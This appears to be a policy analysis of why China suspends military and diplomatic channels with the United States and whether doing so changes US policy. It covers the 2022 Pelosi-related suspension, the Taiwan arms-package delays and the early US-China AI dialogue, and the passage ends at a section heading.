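Washington made a visible concession for the return of counternarcotics work. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department had put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to export to it. The department accused the institute of taking part in the abuse of Uyghurs and other minorities in the western Chinese region of Xinjiang.

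Chinese officials objected that the institute also did laboratory work on illegal drugs, and that Washington could not punish it and then ask for help against fentanyl. The Commerce Department removed it from the list on 16 November 2023, the day after the summit. The State Department defended the removal by citing the steps China was willing to take against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl.

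Beijing suspended the cooperation because of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but restored it in exchange for relief from a sanction that was unrelated to Taiwan and predated the visit by more than two years. The settlement did not address the original grievance. A suspension can therefore remain useful to Beijing long after the event that prompted it, because Washington may offer concessions on an unrelated issue to end it.

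The bargain looks less one-sided given what China did next. Chinese authorities warned the country's chemical companies about selling ingredients for fentanyl, and a joint working group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. That September, China imposed controls on three more of these ingredients. American officials welcomed these steps but asked for more prosecutions, much as they had before the suspension.

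### Migrants and legal assistance

The Woodside readout's passage welcoming cooperation on drugs did not mention migrants or legal assistance. Work on both resumed with less publicity. In February 2024 Alejandro Mayorkas, the US homeland security secretary, met China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, in Vienna. At the end of June a charter flight took 116 Chinese migrants home. The Department of Homeland Security called it the first large flight of its kind since 2018.

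That date suggests Beijing was not taking back many people on charter flights even before it suspended the cooperation in August 2022. By the time Beijing resumed the flights, they were much more valuable to Washington, because American border officers had detained more than 37,000 Chinese citizens at the Mexican border in 2023, roughly ten times as many as the year before.

The return of legal assistance is harder to date because prosecutors' requests are usually confidential. Police contacts on drugs and migration had clearly resumed by the summer of 2024, but that does not show whether China was again answering American requests for evidence in other criminal cases.

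## Why does Beijing cut off talks?

By late 2024 Beijing had reopened most of the channels it closed over Nancy Pelosi's visit, though Washington had not changed its policy on Taiwan. Officials and scholars offer five main explanations for why Beijing closes channels. It may want to punish the United States, to bargain with it, or to keep American forces unsure what the PLA will do. It may believe, as its spokesmen say, that talks are of little use without political trust. Or Chinese officers and diplomats may have to stay silent until the Communist Party's leaders agree on a position, in which case an unanswered call is not a deliberate signal.

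### Punishment

American officials usually treat a suspension as a penalty. Ketian Zhang, a political scientist who studies Chinese coercion, has the most developed theory of when Beijing imposes such penalties. She defines coercion as using or threatening "negative actions to demand a change in the behavior of a target state", according to a University of Pennsylvania summary of her work. Diplomatic sanctions are one of her four types of coercion, alongside economic sanctions, military coercion and pressure from coastguards and other civilian agencies.

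Under Zhang's "cost-balancing theory", Beijing coerces another country when it badly needs a reputation for resolve and the economic cost is low. A review of her book *China's Gambit* (2023) adds that the importance of the issue matters, and that Beijing tends to prefer non-military means. Zhang did not build the theory around defence talks. Her earlier article, *Cautious Bully* (2019), is about China's treatment of other states in the South China Sea.

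Still, suspending military talks meets her conditions well. It is public, doesn't disrupt China's trade, and falls far short of force. If Beijing suspends talks to punish Washington, we would expect it to name the offence publicly and choose channels of little economic value. We would also expect it to act even when Washington can no longer undo the offence, because the penalty is meant to deter whoever plans the next arms sale or visit. The measures of August 2022 fit all three expectations.

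Some PLA writers recommend suspending contact in a crisis. Johnston (2016), in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China*, cites Wang Yong of the PLA's National Defence University, who suggests that suspending diplomatic ties and isolating the other side can sometimes help. Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, write that Beijing has sometimes shut crisis lines to show frustration. They cite the Australian analyst John Garnaut, who says China twice cut the defence telephone link for long periods in protest. They also describe a dialogue between the two countries' joint staffs that met only once. China cancelled the 2018 round over American sanctions on the PLA's weapons-buying department, which Li Shangfu ran.

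However, the severity of Beijing's response does not match the seriousness of the offence. Beijing announced no general suspension after the large arms packages of 2011 and 2025. Zhang's theory can cover these cases if Chinese leaders also weigh diplomatic consequences, such as the risk to a planned visit or summit. But if analysts can add any consequence they identify afterwards, the theory will fit every case and cannot predict when Beijing will cut off talks.

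### Leverage

Beijing could cut off talks as a penalty or as a bargaining tactic. A penalty responds to something Washington has already done and may lapse with time. In bargaining, Beijing would withhold talks until Washington settled an open question in Beijing's favour. This works only if the Americans want the talks more than the Chinese do, and Lloyd Austin's many unanswered requests for talks suggest that they often have.

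The dispute over Elbridge Colby's visit has produced the clearest statements of this view. Zack Cooper, an Asia specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, suspected that Beijing would use a trip by Colby or Pete Hegseth to make Washington "delay, divide or downgrade" the $14 billion arms package, according to Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*. Dennis Wilder, a former senior China expert at the CIA, said Beijing knew Trump would not end arms sales and only wanted to delay the announcement until after Xi's September visit, to spare Xi embarrassment.

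The Straits Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $17.9 billion US arms package* notes that both men were commenting on a *Financial Times* report that Reuters could not immediately verify. In August the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily instead attributed the delay to Beijing's anger over the previous year's arms sales. If so, Beijing was punishing Washington for those sales rather than bargaining over the pending package. How the delay ends may show which account is right. An invitation to Colby while the package is still undecided would suggest a penalty that had ended, while one soon after Trump rejects or shrinks the package would suggest bargaining.

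The best completed example of leverage came in November 2023, when Washington removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist and Beijing agreed to resume counternarcotics cooperation. Johnston describes a tradition in Chinese strategic thought, *quanbian*, that would encourage such a trade. It means weighing the situation and adapting to any change that offers an advantage, which includes looking for ways to link gains on different issues. But in 2003 researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, included handling issues separately among six principles for managing a crisis.

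Leverage does not explain the suspensions that Beijing ended without getting anything, such as those over the arms sales of 2008 and 2010.

### Keeping American forces uncertain

Another explanation, from Kurt Campbell, who later became Joe Biden's coordinator for Asia, is that China wants American forces to operate less often and less close to its borders. Campbell was speaking in Washington in January 2014, soon after a Chinese warship crossed the bow of an American one, the USS Cowpens, at a distance of less than 100 yards. He said this was the main reason the United States had achieved so little in nearly twenty years of seeking rules for such encounters. "They don't want us to have that confidence operating near them," he said, according to Gertz (2014), in *Inside the Ring*.

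Campbell said the Chinese military compared safety agreements to "giving seatbelts to speeders", because an American captain who knows how Chinese ships will behave, and can reach their commander if something goes wrong, may sail closer than he otherwise would. He added that Americans deter an opponent by displaying their strength, whereas the Chinese prefer to keep him uncertain. Stokes and Cooper connect the idea to Thomas Schelling, the American theorist of deterrence, who described threats that leave something to chance. If two sides make a dangerous encounter less likely to escalate, one of them may become more willing to risk it.

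Chinese sources support much of this. Johnston finds that some PLA thinking on deterrence treats uncertainty as useful because it makes an opponent cautious. Some Chinese writers also believe a weaker country should reveal less, so that the stronger one overestimates it. Among the Chinese security experts Haenle spoke to in May and June 2021, some valued military exchanges, but others saw talks about operations as an endorsement of American patrols and thought that reducing uncertainty worked against the PLA's aims. Freeman and McFarland report that Hu Bo of Peking University blames the imbalance of power, and argues that China cannot be as open as the United States while it is weaker.

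Campbell's argument helps explain why the PLA had let the maritime safety talks lapse before Beijing formally cancelled them in 2022. But Beijing has reopened those talks after each break, and in 2026 it was negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, which it would not do if it valued uncertainty above all. The argument also doesn't explain why China stopped discussing climate change and fentanyl, since that would not make American patrols more cautious.

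Some Chinese commentators also worry about the danger. Ng and Liu report that Song Zhongping, a former Chinese military instructor, warned of "a risk of accidental fire" when Beijing cut the defence dialogues in August 2022.

Beijing also likes uncertainty less when it is the side that doesn't know what the other will do. In the autumn of 2020 Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link to reassure his counterpart, and Freeman and McFarland write that China appeared to welcome the call. Stokes and Cooper mention that the PLA itself had earlier used the link to request a conversation with the head of the US Navy after American operations in the South China Sea.

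China's dealings with its neighbours are harder to explain with Campbell's argument. In 2020 Stokes and Cooper observed that Beijing had avoided military and coastguard agreements with nearly all of them. Most of these countries are too weak to threaten China's coast, so Stokes and Cooper suggest that Beijing felt confident it could raise or lower tension with them as it pleased. Beijing later began setting up communication channels with some neighbours. Delaney reported in *China should set US communication channels it offered other countries* that Campbell then asked for the same kind of channels for Washington.

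### Trust first

Chinese officials say that Washington creates the obstacles and so must remove them. In 2021 Tan Kefei, the Defence Ministry spokesman, said the United States should not claim to want a hotline while it was building up its forces in the Asia-Pacific. The ministry gave a similar reason for refusing Austin's call about the balloon in 2023. According to Freeman and McFarland, the reasoning behind these statements is that Washington causes instability by failing to accept China's political system and respect its core interests, and that crisis lines distract from this problem.

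Chinese delegates make the same case in private. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual from August 2026, draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and meetings with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. It reports that in official talks between the two militaries, the Chinese side resists improving crisis procedures unless the agenda also covers the American policies it thinks cause crises. The Americans accept that prevention matters but do not want to spend the meetings arguing about basic policy. The Chinese argument is probably more than public rhetoric, since Chinese officers hold up practical work over it even in private.

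Chinese specialists disagree about whether trust must come before dialogue. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at the PLA's National Defence University, has called for high-level exchanges to resume so that the two militaries can build trust. An observer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments* said the PLA understood the importance of communication channels but political tensions stood in the way.

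Written Chinese guidance, like Yang's view, is generally to keep communicating in a crisis, with one large exception. By 2007 a Chinese foundation with ties to the PLA had agreed with American researchers on a list of crisis principles, including clear and constant communication with the adversary. Chinese specialists now cite these principles routinely. But Johnston reports that Wang Yong and a co-author think the usual principles no longer apply once a crisis threatens "core interests". Beijing considers Taiwan a core interest, so on this reading the advice to keep talking does not apply in the disputes that most often lead to a suspension.

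Trust is not a firm condition for talks. Beijing has repeatedly resumed them while the American arms sales and reconnaissance flights that had offended it continued, and in 2023 it agreed to restore them without any easing of the sanctions on Li. The grievance may be sincere, but Beijing is willing to set it aside when it has other reasons to talk.

### Waiting for the leadership

A call may also go unanswered because news of the crisis is still moving through the Chinese bureaucracy. If a Chinese warship collided with an American one, news would probably travel from the ship to one of the PLA's five theatre commands, according to the Quincy Institute. From there it would go to the military's Office of International Military Cooperation, and then to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The head of that commission's office would probably decide whether to inform him. One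 well-informed Chinese source said Xi would take part only if someone had died or shots had been fired.

The leaders would then have to settle who was to blame, whether the event could have been an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory or to an important political date. They would also consider whether the American response was excessive and whether a third country, such as Japan, was involved. The Quincy Institute finds that Chinese leaders will not reply until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, how to handle it, and what outcome they want.

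An American officer who phones within the hour may therefore reach someone who has no instructions. Freeman and McFarland add that junior Chinese officials who talk to a foreign government risk being accused of foreign influence. It is safest for them to do nothing. A better phone line would not help much. In July 2022, shortly before Pelosi's trip, the research institute Pacific Forum (2022) published an article arguing that another hotline would give "false hope" of settling disputes faster.

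*The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, by the political scientist Tyler Jost, examines security crises from 1949 to 2012. Jost concludes that the design of national security institutions helps to explain most of China's miscalculations in them. When agencies do not share information, leaders cannot evaluate it properly, and each agency can shape its reports to suit its own interests. The 2001 aircraft collision is one of his case studies. Jost set out to explain bad judgements rather than silence, but leaders who distrust their information also have good reason to wait before talking.

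In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Jost argues that when governments divide work among agencies, those agencies may send foreign countries signals that differ from what the leader intended. A curt refusal from the PLA may therefore be harsher than Xi intended.

Chinese experts have long complained about their own system. Johnston writes that before 2013 the top leaders sought consensus, and the party group that was supposed to prepare their decisions sent them problems without options. The Central Military Commission would not take direction from the civilian government, so only the party's highest body could coordinate the two. Evan Medeiros, a former White House director for Asia, blamed the "collective nature" of this system for the failure of hotlines.

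Xi has since centralized power. The Quincy Institute thinks decisions have probably become somewhat quicker, and reports that senior leaders can now watch live video from the scene of an incident. Even before that, Zhang Tuosheng, a Chinese security analyst, wrote that China's crisis-management system had grown steadily stronger over twenty years. If slow consensus were the main cause of silence, the PLA should have become easier to reach under Xi, but it was harder to reach in 2022 and 2023. His purges may have offset part of the improvement, since frightened subordinates are less likely to speak without orders.

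### The first hours

The 2001 collision is the best case for the organisational explanation, because the Foreign Ministry phoned the American ambassador once it had a position. The same explanation may apply to 2016, when a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone back and then ignored them, as a captain without authority to negotiate might well do.

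Six days passed before Jiang Zemin took Bill Clinton's call in 1999. Deliberation could explain the first two, but Beijing had announced its cuts to dialogue by then, so the rest of the delay looks like a choice. The Quincy Institute offers a reason for it that has little to do with punishment. An early call between presidents can push the Chinese leader into a rigid, accusing position, because he has to defend his nationalist credentials before his government has worked out what happened.

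Organisation explains much less about the August 2022 suspension. Beijing had known about Pelosi's plans for two weeks, so nobody had to establish the facts. The Defence Ministry's remark about sincerity also suggests a deliberate snub. The February 2023 balloon case is less clear. The PLA flatly refused to talk to Austin, which normally takes a decision, but the ministry explained the refusal only some days later. Officers may have turned him down because it was the safe answer, and the leadership may have supplied the reason afterwards.

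The PLA does sometimes talk during an incident. Haenle, who was working at the White House when Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable in 2009, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. The call in the autumn of 2020 also got through. By then Beijing had been worrying about an American attack, and unofficial contacts had passed its concerns to the Pentagon. Chinese leaders had time to decide what they wanted to hear, but they do not have that time in the minutes after a collision.

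### The months that follow

The defence policy talks stayed suspended for seventeen months after Pelosi's visit, longer than any bureaucracy needs to decide whether to hold a meeting. Slow organisation can explain only isolated delays near the end, such as part of the wait for the first call between theatre commanders.

Punishment is the explanation that best fits the suspensions of 2008 and 2010, since both faded within a year even though the arms sales went ahead. The 2022 suspension also began as punishment, but the deal over the forensic institute suggests that it became leverage once Washington wanted to resume the cooperation.

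Several resumptions came shortly before or during a Chinese leader's trip to the United States, as in January 2011 and November 2023. Keeping a channel closed does Beijing little harm while it wants nothing from Washington, but more when its own leader needs a successful visit. This resembles the weighing of costs in Ketian Zhang's theory, except that the costs here are diplomatic. The length of a suspension therefore depends partly on the summit calendar, which one would not expect from the original offence or the official talk of trust.

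### Other governments

Beijing also suspends talks with other governments, so neither Taiwan nor American patrols can be the only cause of the practice. In September 2010 it suspended ministerial contacts with Japan after the Japanese coastguard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands. The Quincy Institute says that differences between agencies such as the Foreign Ministry and the PLA influenced how China handled that crisis, as they had in 1999 and 2001. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China froze defence exchanges, and the two countries did not hold their senior defence dialogue again until October 2019. In May 2021 China indefinitely suspended its Strategic Economic Dialogue with Australia, two weeks after Canberra cancelled an Australian state's agreements under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure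 programme. Beijing had largely spared economic talks with the United States in 2022, but the Australian case shows that it does not always do so. Australia had less to offer or withhold than the United States, so the suspension probably carried less risk for China.

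## Does cutting off talks change US policy?

Beijing has cut off or withheld talks with Washington about a dozen times since 1999. In those cases, Washington never canceled the arms sale or lifted the sanction that had started the dispute. But it sometimes waited longer before the next sale, and in 2023 it gave Beijing a concession in return for reopening a channel. The table also includes two cases in which Washington cut off talks.

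| Trigger | Who cut | What stopped | Months until return | What Washington conceded | Did the disputed conduct recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | Beijing | Senior military, arms control and human rights talks | 8½ | Apologies, an explanation, $32.5 million | No, but Washington called it an error |
| Aircraft collision, April 2001 | Beijing | Answers to urgent calls (partial) | Half a day | "Very sorry" letter | Yes, flights resumed in May 2001 |
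| Same collision | Washington | Many military exchanges (partial) | About 18 | Not applicable | Yes, risky interceptions continued |
| Arms package, October 2008 | Beijing | Some military exchanges (partial) | Almost 5 | Nothing | Yes, January 2010 |
| Arms package, January 2010 | Beijing | Military exchanges | Just over 10 | Nothing | Yes, September 2011 |
| Arms package, September 2011 | Beijing | Some exchanges, postponed (partial) | 2½ | Nothing | Yes, after a pause until 2015 |
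| Indictment of hackers, 2014 | Beijing | Cybersecurity working group | Unclear | Nothing known | Yes, more indictments |
| Sanctions on PLA weapons buyers, 2018 | Beijing | One round of joint staff talks | No return by 2020 | Nothing | Sanctions stayed |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Beijing | Three military dialogues, five kinds of civilian cooperation | 17 (range 3 to 25) | Police institute taken off export blacklist | Yes, by other members of Congress |
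| Balloon, February 2023 | Washington | Blinken's trip to Beijing | 4½ | Not applicable | No known repeat |
| Balloon shootdown and sanctions on Li Shangfu, 2023 (disputed) | Beijing | Defence ministers' talks | Almost 17 | Nothing | Sanctions stayed |
| Arms sales, July 2024 | Beijing | Arms control consultations | More than 28, still shut | Nothing | Yes, October 2024 |
| Arms sales, November 2024 (disputed) | Beijing | One defence ministers' meeting | 11 | Nothing | Yes, December 2025 |
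| Arms packages, December 2025 and 2026 (disputed) | Beijing | Visit by Elbridge Colby | Still withheld | $14 billion package on hold, for disputed reasons | No new package by 3 December 2026 |

The count of months starts at the announcement of a cut, or at the trigger if nobody announced one, and ends at the first meeting or call of the kind that had stopped. Where several military channels closed, it ends at the first round of defence policy talks. For the defence ministers, it runs from their last meeting, in November 2022, to the video call of April 2024 described in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024). "Partial" means that much other contact continued, and "disputed" means that accounts of the cause differ.

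The lengths change if different events are counted as the end. The August 2022 suspension lasted fifteen months if it ended when the presidents agreed to restore contacts, the date given in Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The same newspaper mentions the October 2025 meeting in Malaysia between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, which ends the eleven-month gap in the table. Rumsfeld's restrictions lasted about four and a half years if they ended with his own visit to Beijing.

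The table leaves out refusals without a clear cause. In November 2007, for example, China refused to let American minesweepers in distress into Hong Kong. That month it also turned away the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, whose crew had planned to meet their families there for Thanksgiving. The table also leaves out the two-year lapse in talks between regional commanders that ended in September 2026.

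### Stopping the act

Beijing usually cut off talks too late to prevent what it was protesting. Pelosi had already left Taiwan, and the administration had already notified Congress of the arms packages. Washington did not withdraw any of the arms sales of 2008, 2010, 2011, 2024 or 2025. It resumed reconnaissance flights near China five weeks after the 2001 collision.

Taiwan often waits years for weapons it has bought, but this is poor evidence of Chinese pressure. *Abrams Delivered*, by George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, put the value of sales notified to Congress but not yet delivered at $29.72 billion in May 2026. The Washington Times' *The long shadow of delay* (2026) describes decades of such delays. Taiwan was supposed to receive 66 new F-16V fighters in 2024, but the pandemic and production problems held them up, according to local media cited by the Associated Press.

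### Delaying or shrinking the next one

After 2008, the gap between big packages grew from almost sixteen months to nearly twenty, and the third package was followed by a pause that lasted until 2015. Glaser and Noah Munk, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, count this pause among four major disruptions in arms sales in 21 years, along with those in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2026. They write that American officials often delayed sales for fear that supporting Taiwan would undermine cooperation with Beijing.

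However, the pauses did not consistently follow suspensions. Two began before Beijing suspended exchanges in October 2008, and the longest followed the 2011 package, after which Beijing only postponed some exchanges. A president who wants Chinese help may delay a sale whether or not Beijing has recently closed a channel. The ten months without defence talks in 2010 may have made the Obama administration more cautious later, but the dates alone cannot show that.

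There is some evidence that the United States scaled back arms sales to Taiwan in 2011, when Taiwan asked for new F-16s and got upgrades for its old ones. But Trump's first administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16s in 2019. In *Diplomatic gambit*, Buckley and Chang Chien put arms sales to Taiwan during his first term at about $18 billion.

The suspension of July 2024 had no visible effect on US arms sales to Taiwan. Washington approved more sales about three months later, and the record package followed in December 2025, thirteen months after Dong refused to meet Austin.

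Congressional visits also continued after 2022. Senator Ed Markey led a delegation to Taipei nine days after Beijing announced its eight measures, and other delegations followed in 2023 and 2024. Beijing may have had more effect on the next speaker, Kevin McCarthy. He had talked of going to Taiwan but instead met its president, Tsai Ing-wen, in California in April 2023. Taiwanese officials had reportedly suggested California because they feared more Chinese military exercises. If so, the missile launches of August 2022 probably influenced the choice of venue more than the cancelled talks did.

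### Winning a side payment

Washington made concessions in 1999 and 2001, but mainly to settle the incidents themselves. Beijing got no public concession when it resumed military exchanges after the arms sales of 2008 and 2010.

The clearest concession on a side issue came in November 2023, when the United States removed China's police forensic institute from its export blacklist. The concession was modest, and China helped against fentanyl in return. Of the three possible kinds of success, this is the only one with a well-documented exchange.

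### The $14 billion package

The best evidence that Beijing can delay a sale comes from 2026. Congress informally cleared the package in January, according to the German Marshall Fund. The administration planned to send the formal notification in February but put it off after Beijing objected, according to a *Financial Times* account carried by Mint. By early December Trump had still not sent it.

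Officials repeatedly expected an earlier decision on the Taiwan arms package. In August Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, said it would soon go to Congress and that relations with Beijing would not affect it (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026). In September four Republicans called on the administration to release it (CNA, *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*).

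The official explanation is the need to keep munitions for the war with Iran. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao gave this explanation to a Senate subcommittee in May, while also saying that the United States had "plenty" of munitions, according to Responsible Statecraft. But Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) found that the war had significantly strained American stocks and that replacing them would take several years.

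A shortage of munitions cannot explain the whole delay. The war with Iran began in late February, so if the *Financial Times* account is right, the administration probably put off the notification before the fighting started or very soon afterwards. The package also includes a command system and a radar, which are not munitions.

Taiwan's own politics may have contributed to the delay in the spring. Its legislature argued for months before passing a law on 8 May that set spending ceilings for special arms purchases. That dispute cannot explain the delay since the summer.

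Trump may have wanted to use the package to get something from China. After the May summit he said it was in "abeyance" and that his decision depended on China. Buckley and Chang Chien write that he wanted Beijing to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. If so, he was pressing China as well as yielding to its pressure, though Taiwan has to wait either way. No public evidence links any Chinese concession to the delay.

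The upcoming summits were another reason for Trump to wait. Dagens PS's *Trump pausar vapen till Taiwan för 14 miljarder dollar*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported in September that the administration was considering delaying its decision on arms for Taiwan until after the November summit in Shenzhen, and probably until after the G20 summit in December. One source said Trump had suggested waiting until the end of 2028 but met loud opposition from officials who favour a harder line on China. If that is true, avoiding friction before his meetings with Xi was not his only reason for delay.

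Beijing certainly pressed for a delay, but the evidence that it threatened to stop talking is mixed. According to Dagens PS, a senior American official close to the administration said Kyodo was wrong to report that Beijing had threatened to cancel Xi's September visit. But Kyodo had several sources, and the official had reason to deny that Trump had given in to a threat, so the denial weakens the report without disproving it.

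China also had stronger means of pressure than Colby's visit. It supplies rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Trump eased the trade conflict after Beijing restricted their export. Buckley and Chang Chien wrote before the September summit that Xi could hint at tighter restrictions, or at skipping the G20, if the sale went ahead. Trump would probably give up much more to avoid those outcomes than to have a Pentagon official visit a Chinese military university.

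Beijing has probably gained a delay of most of a year, though the war and Trump's own plans contributed. Its refusal to receive Colby seems to have mattered little. The prospect of more meetings with Xi probably mattered more, and a government can apply similar pressure by keeping its leader away from a summit.

### What would separate the explanations

If Washington approved the radar and the command system but held back the Patriot missiles, that would support the munitions explanation. Approving Patriots for other foreign buyers while Taiwan waited would count strongly against that explanation.

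The timing of Trump's decision on the package will be another test. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and no later summit has a public date. If Trump approves the whole package soon after the G20 and the end of the truce, he was probably waiting for a convenient moment. If he extends the truce and schedules more meetings, the same motive could keep the package on hold well into 2027.

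Only records or testimony from the negotiations could show that there was a bargain or a threat, though a Chinese concession soon after an extension of the hold would suggest one. The final value of the package also matters. Ronan Fu, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told CNA that Washington might divide the package but would probably sell roughly the same amount. In that case, Beijing would have delayed the sale without reducing it.

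### The American argument over talks

Many American critics of military exchanges believe that Washington wants them too much. Randall Schriver, who worked on China at the Pentagon under Clinton, made this argument in 2000, according to Kan's summary. He said the United States had "failed miserably" to learn about the PLA's modernisation, while China had shaped the behaviour of some Americans, whom he called "ardent suitors". He thought meetings between senior officials were still useful, though they were mostly exchanges of talking points. In 2011, after serving in the State Department, he called for fewer military contacts.

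Larry Wortzel, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, was more worried about what the PLA learned. He said the Clinton administration had given PLA officers broad access to American warships, exercises and even manuals. In contrast, he called the air defence centre China showed the US defence secretary in 1998 "a hollow shell". He wanted to limit exchanges to strategic subjects such as Taiwan, missile defence and the spread of weapons.

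Defenders of the exchanges answer that even an unequal visit teaches the US something. Kenneth Allen and Eric McVadon, two other former attachés, wrote in 1999 that the American military learned about the PLA from every exchange. Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific during the 2001 collision, later helped lead a task force that recommended a regular high-level dialogue on military strategy. In 2014 two US Air Force generals argued that growing distrust made better communication more urgent, because American and Chinese forces were meeting more often and at closer range.

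The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, explained in 1999 why both camps were likely to be disappointed. Americans wanted to start with low-level contacts and build up to strategic agreement. The PLA wanted agreement on strategy first, and treated the whole military relationship as a political matter. Kurt Campbell similarly wrote in 2005 that security ties could follow the wider relationship but not lead it.

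Following the sceptics' advice not to chase meetings may deny Beijing leverage without making anyone safer. The years after 2001 are a rough test of that advice. Rumsfeld restricted contacts, and the PLA spent years seeking a visit from him. That supports Schriver's point about eagerness, since the side that wants a meeting less has more control over its terms. But Chinese forces did not become more careful as a result, and they harassed American surveillance ships in 2009.

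The disagreement is smaller in practice, because Schriver and Wortzel both saw some use in strategic talks and neither argued against answering the phone in a crisis. Washington could keep asking for working crisis lines and safety meetings while showing less interest in ceremonial visits, though it would then lose some of what the attachés learned.

### What the practice costs China

A suspension also deprives the PLA of things it wants. Its officers used the October 2010 maritime safety meeting to complain about American reconnaissance, and cancelling such meetings takes away that opportunity. If Wortzel was right about how much they learned from American ships and exercises, they also lose that chance to learn. In the autumn of 2020, when China's leaders feared an American attack, they needed a call from General Milley to reassure them.

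The Chinese Defence Ministry now says openly that it values strategic communication with the American military and that stable military relations serve both countries (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). The ministry said this when relations were good, so the statement does not show what Beijing would sacrifice in a crisis. But it will make it harder to defend any future claim that the talks are only a favour to Washington.

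Even a successful delay may lead to a worse dispute later. The German Marshall Fund argues that Beijing sees the hold on the $14 billion package as proof that it has a say in the timing of arms sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it. Chinese leaders may then feel they have to respond more harshly because they had come to believe they had stopped the sale.

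### Has a closed channel caused an accident?

No public evidence links a collision or death to Beijing's closure of a channel. The only fatal collision in this record, in 2001, happened while the channels were open and after American officers had used them to complain about dangerous flying.

Dangerous encounters continued even in years when the two militaries had frequent contact. In April 2014, four months after the near-collision with the USS Cowpens, the Chinese navy and others approved a code for unplanned encounters at sea. China had blocked the code in 2012. That August, in a busy year for military exchanges, a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea.

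One reason is that the PLA often flies close on purpose. According to Kan, its officers at the October 2010 meeting rejected the idea of an accident and said that American operations would be to blame for any collision. A meeting will not make officers who hold that position fly more carefully. But two months later China's defence minister, Liang Guanglie, acknowledged the risk of an accident, comparing it to a gun that goes off while someone is cleaning it.

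The record is weaker evidence of how a closed channel would affect the response to a collision, because none occurred during the long suspensions of defence talks in 2010 and 2022–2023. The Pentagon counted 180 dangerous interceptions by Chinese pilots in the two years to October 2023. Many took place while the talks were suspended, and a small error in any of those could have caused a collision.

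## What AI channels exist, and how have they fared?

Beijing had no official AI talks with Washington to suspend when it drew up its list of measures in August 2022. The two governments first met on AI in May 2024 and did not meet again until September 2026, when they agreed on a regular AI Dialogue and an AI incident channel. No public record shows China suspending any of these talks. The 2024 talks lapsed mostly because of a change of government in Washington. By late November 2026, neither government had announced that the new channel was working.

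### From Woodside to Geneva

At their Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI and to restore the military talks. Officials met in Geneva to discuss AI six months later. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest.

Technology officials led the American delegation, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's. The two American leaders were the senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's science and industry ministries, economic planning commission and internet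 regulator played a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Geopolitechs infers from this that Washington treated the meeting as specialised work on AI safety and national security, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Beijing had once seen the climate talks, which it suspended in 2022, in much the same way.

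### Why no second round followed

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Asia Society writes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's post survived the change of administration, and attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

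That explains the silence from January 2025, when Trump took office, but not the eight months before, when Biden's officials were still in office. Beijing suspended the arms control consultations during those months, but its announcement did not mention AI, and there is no public evidence that it refused a second AI meeting. Perhaps neither side was in a hurry after such modest results in Geneva.

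In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. China had suspended arms control talks four months earlier, so Beijing was willing to agree on a nuclear principle at the presidential level while its diplomats refused to discuss nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither government a way to check what the other was doing, and it set up no further meetings.

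Researchers kept talking during the gap. The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua had been running unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Computer scientists from China and the West also met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, first in England in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting, in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Participants in such meetings can test ideas before officials take them up, but they cannot make commitments for a government or take its calls in a crisis.

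### The agreement of May 2026

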